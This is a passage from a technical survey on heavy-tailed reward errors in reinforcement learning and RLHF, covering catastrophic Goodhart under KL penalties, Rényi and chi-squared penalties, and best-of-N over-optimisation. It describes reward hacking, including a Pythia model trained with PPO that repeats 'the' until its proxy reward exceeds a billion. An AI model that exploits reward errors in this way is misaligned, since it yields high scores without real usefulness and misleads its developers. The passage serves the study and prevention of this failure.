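where s′ is the next state and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and a faulty reward of 1,000 arrives in state C. The value of C rises by 100. The next time the learner moves from B to C, the value of B rises by about 10, although nothing unusual happened in B. A later move from A to B raises the value of A by about 1. If the learner visits B often before it has corrected C, the error in B keeps growing.

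Limiting the temporal-difference error bounds the damage from one update, but a fixed limit creates a lasting bias when rewards are asymmetric. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1,000 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise, with no future value, has a true value of 1. If errors are limited to between −10 and 10, each large reward raises the estimate only as much as a reward of about 10 would. The upward and downward steps then balance at an estimate of 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. A limit that rises with the number of visits removes this bias in the long run, for the same reason as the rising cutoff in Heavy-Q-Learning.

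### Importance weights

Offline evaluation can produce heavy tails even when rewards are bounded. Inverse propensity weighting divides each logged reward by the probability of the logged action, and these inverse probabilities multiply over many steps.

Suppose an old policy chose between two actions at random, and we want to evaluate a new policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In a 20-step episode, the chance that all the old policy's actions match the new policy's is about one in a million. A matching episode gets an importance weight of about a million, and all other episodes get zero. If episodes instead have random lengths, with a 10% chance of ending after each step, the weights follow a power law with an index of about 1.15. The weighted rewards can then have infinite variance, even if every episode's reward is 0 or 1.

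The log-sum-exponential estimator, which Behnamnia and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the influence of such weights. For weighted rewards z₁, …, zₙ and a negative parameter λ, it is

(1/λ) · log((exp(λz₁) + … + exp(λzₙ))/n).

When λ is negative, a very large positive weighted reward z makes exp(λz) almost zero, so increasing z further hardly changes the estimate. For 999 weighted rewards of 1 and one of 1,000, the plain average is 2.0, while the estimator gives 1.01 with λ = −0.1 and 1.63 with λ = −0.001. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the plain average.

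As with the other robust estimators, the lower value is better only if the large observation is overrepresented in the sample. Unlike an extreme gain, a single extreme loss can dominate the result, because exp(λz) becomes very large when z is very negative. The estimator therefore suits non-negative rewards such as clicks and purchases better than trading profits.

Behnamnia and colleagues bound the regret of a policy learned from n logged rounds. When the weighted rewards have a finite moment of order 1+ε, the bound shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), the same rate as for the robust means in the previous section.

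### Heavy-tailed gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. To reuse data from a slightly older policy, they multiply each sample's contribution by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. These ratios are importance weights too, so the gradients can be heavy-tailed even if the rewards are not.

If a robot draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1 and training only shifts the mean, the ratios of new to old action probabilities follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but has finite variance. If training instead raises the variance from 1 to v, the ratios have a tail index of v/(v − 1). The index is 3 for v = 1.5 and 2 for v = 2, so the ratios have infinite variance once the policy's variance has doubled. Clipping the rewards wouldn't help, because the extreme values come from the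 probabilities.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, stops rewarding changes to an action's probability once the ratio moves too far from 1, typically by more than 20%. This limit works in only one direction for each action. If an action did worse than expected and its probability has risen anyway, PPO does not limit the ratio, so that training can undo the change, and a large ratio can still produce extreme gradients.

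### Neural networks

Zhuang and Sui also adapted their truncation rule to DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Their version, Heavy-DQN, truncates rewards with a cutoff that rises as the learner gathers experience. Because exactly the same state rarely recurs, the algorithm groups similar states with a hash function and counts visits to each group. The cutoff after n visits is (Cn)^(1/(1+ε)), where the user has to choose C.

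An experiment compared Heavy-DQN with DQN on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The rewards had added symmetric noise with tail index 1.1, and each method ran with 24 random seeds. Heavy-DQN quickly reached a nearly optimal policy, while DQN without clipping and DQN with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5 got stuck on worse policies. With the best setting found, C = 0.015 and ε = 0.05, Heavy-DQN's cutoff rises from about 1.5 after 100 visits to 118 after 10,000.

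This is encouraging evidence about heavy-tailed *errors*. All the extreme rewards in the test were artificial noise, so discarding them lost nothing useful. A task with rare but real large rewards would be harder, because the algorithm could discard those rewards in states it has seldom visited.

No theorem covers Heavy-DQN. Zhuang and Sui's guarantees apply to tables of values, and those of Huang and colleagues to linear formulas. Ye and colleagues' bound applies to neural networks in principle, but only for contextual bandits, and it grows with the eluder dimension. Even a network with one hidden unit can output zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction. In high dimensions, exponentially many such regions fit without overlapping, and a learner can infer almost nothing about one region from data in another. The eluder dimension can therefore grow exponentially with the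 number of inputs, which makes the regret bound larger than any realistic number of rounds.

The algorithm is also hard to run with a neural network. Each fit must find the function that does best in its worst comparison with any other function, and Catoni's estimator needs a different setting for each pair. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are not easy to implement and leave general decision processes to future work.

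## When a KL penalty fails to contain reward errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty in RLHF can fail completely when errors in the score have a heavy upper tail. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true utility than that policy. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

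### Higher scores for almost no divergence

The proof builds such a policy directly. Let q be the probability that the starting policy produces a response that scores above some high threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all these responses by the same factor, so that their total becomes c/t for some constant c, and scale down all other responses to make room. The probability that moves goes from responses with a below-average mean score to responses that score above t, so the average score rises by at least about (c/t) × t = c. The KL divergence from the starting policy is

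(c/t) · log((c/t)/q) + (1 − c/t) · log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q)).

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) · log(1/q) once t is larger than c. With a heavy tail, q eventually exceeds exp(−μt) for any μ > 0, so log(1/q) is below μt and the first term is below cμ. Since μ can be as small as we like, the divergence tends to zero, while the gain in score stays at c or more.

If scores have a minimum of 1 and exceed t with probability t^(−3), responses that score above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the gain is then about 15 rather than 10.

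| Threshold t | Share above t before | Share above t after | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

For comparison, if a score has a standard normal distribution, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most √(2d), so 0.02 nats can raise it by at most 0.2. With a heavy tail, the gain can grow even as the divergence shrinks. If we raise the share of scores above t to t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, then at t = 10¹⁰ the average score rises by 150 for a divergence of about 0.0000005 nats.

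Utility hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in all but a tiny share of cases. If utility has a standard normal distribution under the starting policy, a divergence of 0.02 nats can't move its average by more than 0.2 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that when utility has a light upper tail, any rise in its average must shrink to zero as the divergence does. The average can still fall a lot if utility has a heavy lower tail and the high-scoring responses are the disastrous ones.

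The result for distributions of scores also applies to language models, which choose one token at a time. Raising the probability of every complete response that scores above t determines the probability of each next token given the text so far, and those probabilities define a policy. A real network may not be able to represent this policy, because it would have to predict early in a response which continuations lead to an extreme score.

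### Why a stronger penalty does not help

For any β, the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's original probability by exp(U/β), up to a normalising constant. The best achievable value of the objective is

β · log E[exp(U/β)],

where the average is over the starting policy. The average inside the logarithm is the moment generating function of U at 1/β, which is infinite for every β exactly when U has a heavy upper tail. The objective then has no maximum, however large β is.

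Real scores have a maximum, so the objective has one too, but the penalty needed to keep the policy from concentrating on top-scoring responses may be too strong to be useful. Suppose the scores above have the same tail, but any score over 10,000 is recorded as 10,000. About one response in 10¹² from the reference policy gets the top score. The optimal policy mostly produces such responses if β is below about 360, and almost never does if β is well above that. But at β = 360, the penalty is so strong that the average score of all other responses can improve by only about 0.002.

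Limiting the KL divergence doesn't help either. With a limit of 0.5 nats, a policy that uses all of the allowed divergence to raise a standard normal utility gains 1 point. If it instead favors responses that score above 10,000 under the uncapped tail, it gains about 330 points. Favoring responses that score above 1,000,000 gains it about 20,000. Kwa and colleagues expect that a policy under such a limit would give up quality, because using divergence to improve quality raises the score less than using it elsewhere.

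Limiting the *average* score would make things worse. If the objective stops rewarding increases in the average above a set level, the policies that maximize it reach that level with rare extreme responses and otherwise copy the starting policy, so utility does not improve. Limiting each individual score prevents the failure if the limit is low enough.

### Light-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues also state a theorem that if the error X and the utility V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without bound as β goes to zero. Their printed proof is circular because it assumes that the average utility goes to infinity. But when both tails are lighter than every exponential, the result follows from the formula for the optimal policy. The factor exp(U/β) in that formula equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so with independent error, the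 policy favours useful responses exactly as strongly as it would if the scores contained no error.

Error still makes the policy move further to achieve the same rise in utility. Suppose utility is standard normal, the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and β = 0.5. Average utility then rises by 2 and average error by 8, at a divergence of 10 nats. Without the error, the same rise in utility would require a divergence of only 2 nats.

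The theorem is too broad because it includes exponential tails. Suppose utility is standard normal and the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1. At β = 1.1, the optimal policy has an average utility of 0.91 and an average error of 11. At β = 1.01, these averages are 0.99 and 101. At β = 1 or below, exp(X/β) has an infinite average, so no optimal policy exists and the theorem's limit is undefined. Utility therefore never rises by more than 1, however much the developer weakens the penalty.

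El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same plateau when a selector keeps only responses above a score threshold. With utility spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential error with mean 0.1, average utility levels off at 0.90. If the mean error is 1, it levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random choice. A KL-penalised policy approaches the same values as β falls towards the mean error. In best-of-N simulations by Gui and colleagues, utility kept rising with normal error, showed no downturn with Laplace error, and rose and then fell with Student's t error.

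### Error that depends on utility

The assumption that reward errors are independent of a response's true quality is more doubtful. A reward model is likely to make its largest errors on unusual responses, and those responses may also be worse than average. If they are, normally distributed errors are enough to make the optimal policy harmful.

Suppose half of the starting policy's responses are good, with utility 1, and half are bad, with utility −1. The reward model's error is normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty weakens.

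| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 | −0.76 |

A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The reversal happens because the advantage of higher utility grows in proportion to 1/β, while the advantage of a larger spread grows in proportion to 1/β². A weak enough penalty therefore always favours the responses with the noisiest scores. The noise in this example is systematic, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed.

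Dependence is less harmful if utility and error are jointly normal. Average utility then changes by the covariance of utility and score, divided by β, so it rises at every β as long as the score is positively correlated with utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reaches a similar result for threshold selection, and according to its abstract, dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This is true of the paper's normal model, in which utility is also assumed to vary more than the error. Without that assumption, optimisation can make the responses worse from the start. This happens, for example, if utility has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.6, because the covariance of utility and score is then −0.2. The example of good and bad responses shows that the claim does not hold for all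 light-tailed distributions, even when the score is positively correlated with utility under the starting policy.

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage if they depend on utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is thickest for the worst responses. Average utility then falls to minus infinity as the score cutoff rises. But a heavier tail is not always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, utility is never negative and large errors mostly accompany low utility. When only scores above m are selected, average utility shrinks like m^(−a), where a is the error's tail index, which is smaller for heavier tails. Raising m tenfold therefore divides average utility by 100 if a is 2, and by 1,000 if a is 3.

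Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores, and their theorem implies that light-tailed error that is independent of utility should not cause over-optimisation. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that utility eventually falls as training moves a policy further from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that error and utility are not independent, because policies with high error also activate features that people dislike. They mention two other possible explanations. Better search methods might still find heavy tails in open reward models, or the models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

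The first explanation seems the most plausible because it assumes nothing unusual. In the table above, utility rises, peaks at a divergence of about half a nat and then falls, as observed. But many kinds of dependence would give such a curve, so the curve alone doesn't show which one produced it.

### Whether training finds these policies

The theorem shows that policies with high scores and low utility exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score highly. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow during training, in which case utility might grow too.

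Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it has sampled. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, the starting policy produces a response that scores this high once in 10¹² attempts, so a run that samples a million responses has a one-in-a-million chance of including one. The highest score among a million samples would typically be around 100. Whether training then reaches 10,000 depends on whether the responses near 100 resemble those with still higher scores. If they share a feature that the policy can exaggerate step by step, training can raise the score gradually. If the enormous score belongs to an isolated string of nonsense, training would have to sample that string by chance.

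Kwa and colleagues built a case in which a model could easily exploit errors in its reward. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia language model with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in a response. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically during training to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, they repeated "the" a huge number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

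This result shows that PPO can keep increasing a reward error despite a KL penalty when the error is large and easy to increase. It's weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, because every extra "the" brought the policy closer to the exploit. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

### Penalties that grow faster

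KL divergence can stay small despite rare, extreme changes because it averages the *logarithm* of how much more likely each response has become. In the example with t = 10,000, the high-scoring responses are a billion times more likely than before, but the logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, and it applies to just one response in 1,000.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, over responses from the new policy, and subtracts 1. It is about a million in this example, because a ratio of a billion occurs one time in 1,000. Both divergences belong to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of a new policy from the starting policy is

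D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[ratio^α],

where the average is now over the starting policy. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is log(1 + chi-squared). When t rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.0003, but the order-2 divergence rises from 13.8 to 18.4. A policy can no longer hide an exploit by making it rarer and more extreme.

The order has to be high enough for the tail. At order 1.25, the divergence in the same example falls from 0.65 to 0.07, so catastrophic Goodhart is still possible. In general, a power-law tail with index a calls for an order above a/(a − 1), which is 1.5 for an index of 3 and 3 for an index of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues impose an equivalent moment condition when they derive the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence. Apart from cases where the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses,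 that policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α − 1)) if the score U exceeds a threshold t, and by zero otherwise.

For α = 2, the factor is proportional to U − t. If the threshold t is 0, a response that scores 100 gets ten times the weight of one that scores 10. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get about 10³⁹ times the weight. Extreme scores have less influence here because the weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation for this, but the truncation removes low scores.

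*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared penalty to address a different problem, a reward model trained on too few comparisons. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL-penalised policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times more likely than under the reference policy, while adding a chi-squared penalty limits this ratio to roughly 1 + R/β. For R/β = 20, the limits are about 485 million and 21. The paper's method, χPO, makes a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Its guarantee assumes bounded rewards and contains a factor that grows exponentially with the bound, so it does not cover heavy tails.

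### What the penalties guarantee

If scores have finite variance, as they do under power laws with an index above 2, the average score can rise by at most the scores' standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the running example, a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 0.12, whereas a KL divergence of 0.02 allowed a rise of 15 or more.

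A limit on the proxy reward does not guarantee utility, however. Suppose utility is standard normal and an independent error has the tail x^(−3). At an order-2 divergence of 0.02, the policy that maximizes the score raises it by 0.19, of which 0.11 is utility. If the developer allows a divergence of about 15 nats, the threshold t rises to 100 and the average score to about 300, but average utility is only 0.02 above its starting value. The penalty helps here only if it's strong enough to keep the policy out of the region where errors dominate.

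Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on utility itself. They measure proxy and utility in standard deviations under the starting policy, and let r be the correlation between the two under that policy. Then

gain in utility ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared)).

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise utility by at least half a standard deviation. If it raises the proxy by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the bound does not guarantee any gain in utility. The exploit with t = 10,000 raises the proxy by about 17 standard deviations, but its divergence of a million makes the second term 600, so the bound correctly guarantees no gain.

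The bound requires finite variances, but not independence or light tails. It also requires the correlation r, which developers can estimate only from responses whose utility they know. A heavy tail makes that estimate unreliable, because a sample that misses the rare, enormous errors would make the proxy look more accurate than it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a training method on the same framework.

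Zhang and colleagues give a bound for scores that are sub-Weibull with parameter θ. For a policy with Rényi divergence D_α, the average proxy reward rises by at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the scores and K depends on α and θ. The bound stays finite for any finite divergence, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart for heavy tails of this kind. It excludes power laws, the case with the most dramatic failures, although the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers many of them.

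The constants are also very large. For θ = 0.25 and α = 2, K is about 29.5, and the bound allows the score to rise by about 12 million times C even if the policy hasn't changed. The bound's advantage over Cauchy–Schwarz is at large divergences, where it grows like a power of D_α instead of exponentially.

### Experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the two penalties is about one standard error.

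In a simulation of insulin treatment, what the penalty compared mattered more than the choice of divergence. With either divergence, penalising changes in the choice of action in each state left patients no better off than the starting policy did, because small changes in dose added up over time and led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each state and took each action there cut the losses by about a third, again with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

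Zhang and colleagues tested heavy tails directly. They fine-tuned a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on chat data, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model. They standardised the scores and raised them to the power 6, 8 or 10 to make the tails heavier, with power 1 as the unaltered case. Every ten steps, they scored the policy on 128 separate prompts with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. β was 1 in every run, and α ranged from 1 (KL) to 10.

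Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but with powers above 1, the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed. With α between 2 and 10, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off for every power tested.

These results agree with the theory, but the comparison was unequal. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β imposes a stronger penalty. A larger β might have prevented the collapse under KL too. Raising scores to a power also changes their size relative to β, so the runs don't separate the effect of a heavier tail from the effect of a weaker penalty. The training method compares four responses to each prompt, and if it also rescales their rewards, as its standard form does, the rescaling removes much of the tail before the policy is updated.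 A fairer test would tune β separately for each penalty and compare the best results, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

High-order divergences are also hard to estimate. If a policy exploits the reward model once in 1,000 responses, about 98% of batches of 16 responses will contain no exploit, and the measured divergence will be close to zero. In the remaining batches the estimate will be very large, so a penalty meant to contain heavy-tailed rewards can itself be heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues used only 16 prompts to estimate the divergence during evaluation, which adds uncertainty to the curves they plot against it.

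As a check, they added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the scores instead of transforming them. The judge's score again rose and levelled off. But they report these runs only for orders of 2 and above, so the check doesn't show that KL would have done worse. The noise also has mean zero for every response, so it doesn't change any policy's expected reward. It makes learning harder, as in a bandit problem with noisy rewards, but it creates no overrated responses for a policy to exploit.

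The token attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 is their only experiment in which the large errors were not deliberately built into the scores, but it also kept β fixed at 1 for both penalties. The judge in the power experiments was a smaller model from the same Skywork family, so its favorable ratings are limited evidence that the responses were good.

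## Error tails in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and a larger N optimises the proxy more strongly. Whether a larger N improves the responses depends on the errors in the highest proxy rewards.

### Only the top scores count

Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N·u^(N−1), where u is the quantile of its score, from 0 to 1, among all the responses the model might give to the prompt. At N = 64, this factor is 64 at the top and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the median. The selected response comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%.

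Let Q(u) be the average true utility of responses at quantile u. The winner's expected utility is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

An additional response changes the selection only if it scores higher than the current best, so the gain from one more sample depends mainly on the slope of Q near the quantile 1 − 1/N. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q always rises, meaning that higher scores go with higher average utility, additional samples never reduce V. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak, and the best N is the first at which another sample no longer increases V.

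Errors in the responses a reward model ranks highest do little damage until N is large enough that a sample is likely to include one of those responses. If the model is wrong only about its top 0.1% of responses, best-of-N selects one of them about 6% of the time at N = 64 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000. These errors would barely change a benchmark score averaged over all responses.

### Three kinds of independent error

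Gui and colleagues first consider a score that is the sum of a bounded utility and an independent error. A high score can then come from high utility or a large error, and the error's tail determines which is more likely.

For example, suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct, with utility 1, and half are wrong, with utility 0. The table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions, each with scale 1.

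| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a wrong answer has a true reward of 0 and a correct answer has a true reward of 1. A wrong answer then needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct answer needs an error of 9. Under a normal distribution, the larger error is more than 10,000 times less likely. Under a Laplace distribution, it is 2.7 times less likely, however high the score. Under a Student's t-distribution, the two errors become almost equally likely as the score rises, so an extreme score gives almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

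Best-of-N has three possible outcomes here. With normal error, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, but slowly, because the top score grows only like √(log N). With Laplace error, accuracy levels off at 73% and is within one percentage point of that by N = 10. With Student's t error, accuracy peaks and then falls back to 50%, the same as choosing at random. More generally, utility returns to its average before selection, which Gui and colleagues call the prior mean. They calculate that the best N in this example is 11, compared with 5 for one degree of freedom and 22–24 for five.

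For a power-law error with index a, the advantage of best-of-N selection over random choice eventually shrinks like N^(−1/a), which can be too slow to matter. At N = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for an index of 2.5 but 0.81 for an index of 30. An error with an index of 30 is heavy-tailed, but it behaves much like normal error at any practical N.

These results closely match two theorems that Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 for a rule that keeps every response scoring above a threshold. The best-of-N winner typically scores about as high as the top 1/N of responses, so raising N is much like raising the threshold.

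Both theorems assume that the error is independent of utility. Under the first, average utility returns to its original value as the threshold rises if the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense) and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under the second, average utility grows without bound if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit. Neither theorem covers exponential tails, which produce the Laplace plateau when utility is bounded.

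For power laws, "sufficiently lighter" means that utility's tail index must exceed the error's by more than 1. If the error's tail falls as x^(−3) and utility's as x^(−3.5), only about 1% of the responses that score above 10,000 have a huge true utility, but the average utility of that 1% is about 14,000. The average utility of all the selected responses is therefore around 140, and it keeps growing as the threshold rises, even though a growing majority of them score highly because of error. When true utility has a heavy tail, as with trading profits, hard selection can be worthwhile despite heavy-tailed error.

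### Controlled scores, uncontrolled utility

Best-of-N limits how far the proxy reward can rise even when its errors have heavy tails, which is compatible with the return to the prior mean. It makes no response more than N times as likely as before, whereas the policies behind catastrophic Goodhart could make a response a billion times more likely while barely increasing the KL divergence. At N = 64, best-of-N has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 31, whatever the distribution of scores. If the scores have finite variance, their average can therefore rise by at most 5.6 standard deviations.

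The winner's average score keeps rising as N grows, but slowly. If each candidate's score is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−3), the winner's average score is about 5.4 at N = 64 and 54 at N = 64,000.

None of this guarantees any utility. In the example with Student's t error, the winner's score grows without limit while its accuracy falls back to 50%. The control on the proxy reward limits how far the score can rise but doesn't ensure that the rise is real, so utility can still return to its prior mean. The factor of N does give some protection against rare disasters, because best-of-N with N = 64 returns a one-in-a-million response at most 64 times in a million.

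### When wrong answers have noisier scores

Error that is independent of utility can cancel the benefit of selection, but in the limit the winner is no worse than a random choice. As with a weak KL penalty, error that depends on utility can do more harm, even when every error is normal. Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of utility has a wider error than all others, the winner's utility approaches that level as N grows, so best-of-N eventually returns the worst answers if those have the widest errors.

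Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A score of 6 is five standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only four for wrong ones, so a wrong answer is about 110 times more likely to score above 6. The higher mean helps correct answers at moderate scores, but the wider spread of wrong answers outweighs it at extreme scores.

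Yano and colleagues describe best-of-N on problems with checkable answers as a contest between these two tails. Among N responses, the best correct answer competes with the best wrong one. Let μc and σc be the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μw and σw those of wrong answers. For normal scores, the top of a large sample is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the two top scores are equal when

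μc + σc√(2 log N) = μw + σw√(2 log N).

Solving for N gives the turning point

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, N* is about 7 for a spread gap of 0.5 and about 3,000 for a spread gap of 0.25. N* is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the estimated spread.

The turning point can also be far from the best N. The table shows best-of-N accuracy for the two spread gaps when half of all answers are correct and σc = 1.

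| N | Spread gap 0.5 (N* about 7) | Spread gap 0.25 (N* about 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 32 | 56% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 63% |

With the larger gap, accuracy peaks near N*. With the smaller gap, it peaks at around N = 32 and has fallen 11 percentage points by N*, because wrong answers start being selected more often long before their top score catches up. Yano and colleagues note that N* marks where the top scores cross, not the exact optimum, though it agreed well with the observed best N in their synthetic tests. The second column shows that the two do not always agree.

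When errors follow a power law, accuracy as N grows depends on how heavy the score tails of correct and wrong answers are. If correct answers have the heavier tail, accuracy approaches 100%, so a heavy tail is not necessarily a problem. If both groups have the same error distribution with tail index 3, the one-point advantage of correct answers becomes negligible at extreme scores, and accuracy returns to the share of correct answers among all responses. But if the errors of wrong answers are twice as large, their tail is 2³ = 8 times as heavy, and accuracy falls from 50% at N = 1 to 1/9, or 11%.

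### Simulations and answer pools

Gui and colleagues tested their theory in 162 synthetic settings, which combined three distributions of utility, nine types of error and six correlations between score and utility. Each setting used 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. When utility was uniformly distributed, errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom caused a clear decline at every correlation, while normal and Laplace errors caused none.

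A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility.

In another 12 settings, the errors were normally distributed but their spread depended on utility. Utility clearly declined in four of the six settings where the worst answers had the widest errors. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations, ending below random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, utility still declined after N = 32, even though the reward model's ranking accuracy was 83%, which would be a respectable benchmark result.

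The simulations mostly agree with the mathematics because they use the same assumptions. Real reward models failed much less often. Gui and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored the answers with and without the questions. None showed a statistically supported decline when given the questions.

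The only clear failure occurred when the Tulu-3 reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. When the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced each question with a placeholder, accuracy fell by less than 1 point, which could have been chance. The unfamiliar format may therefore have mattered more than the missing questions.

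They also used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were more accurate on average than the full set of 32. The six exceptions all involved writing short Python programs. In only one of these did accuracy clearly rise and then fall, peaking at N = 2 and dropping 6 points by N = 32. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as selection began, by 8 to 17 points in total. The high-scoring wrong programs were polished, and they were longer and more likely to contain valid code than other wrong programs.

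The six reward models judged code poorly throughout the ranking, with ranking accuracies between 39% and 54% on the programming task, so these failures are not evidence of a hidden fault in otherwise good models. The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With the reward model Eurus, the top four responses were 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 and 13 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The data include only 32 responses per prompt, so they cannot show faults that appear at larger N.

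Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report larger declines in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

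They also report a rise and fall on GSM8K for a 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Gui and colleagues found no supported decline when they used the same reward model on Qwen's answers, so the language model that writes the answers probably matters too. Neither result establishes a heavy tail, because wrong answers whose scores had a wider normal distribution would produce the same curve.

Yu and colleagues reduced the declines by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score. With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on that task even with the penalty.

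### Auditing the top scores and stopping early

The audit that Gui and colleagues propose measures utility at the top of the ranking directly. It requires a pool of responses with known correctness and has three steps:

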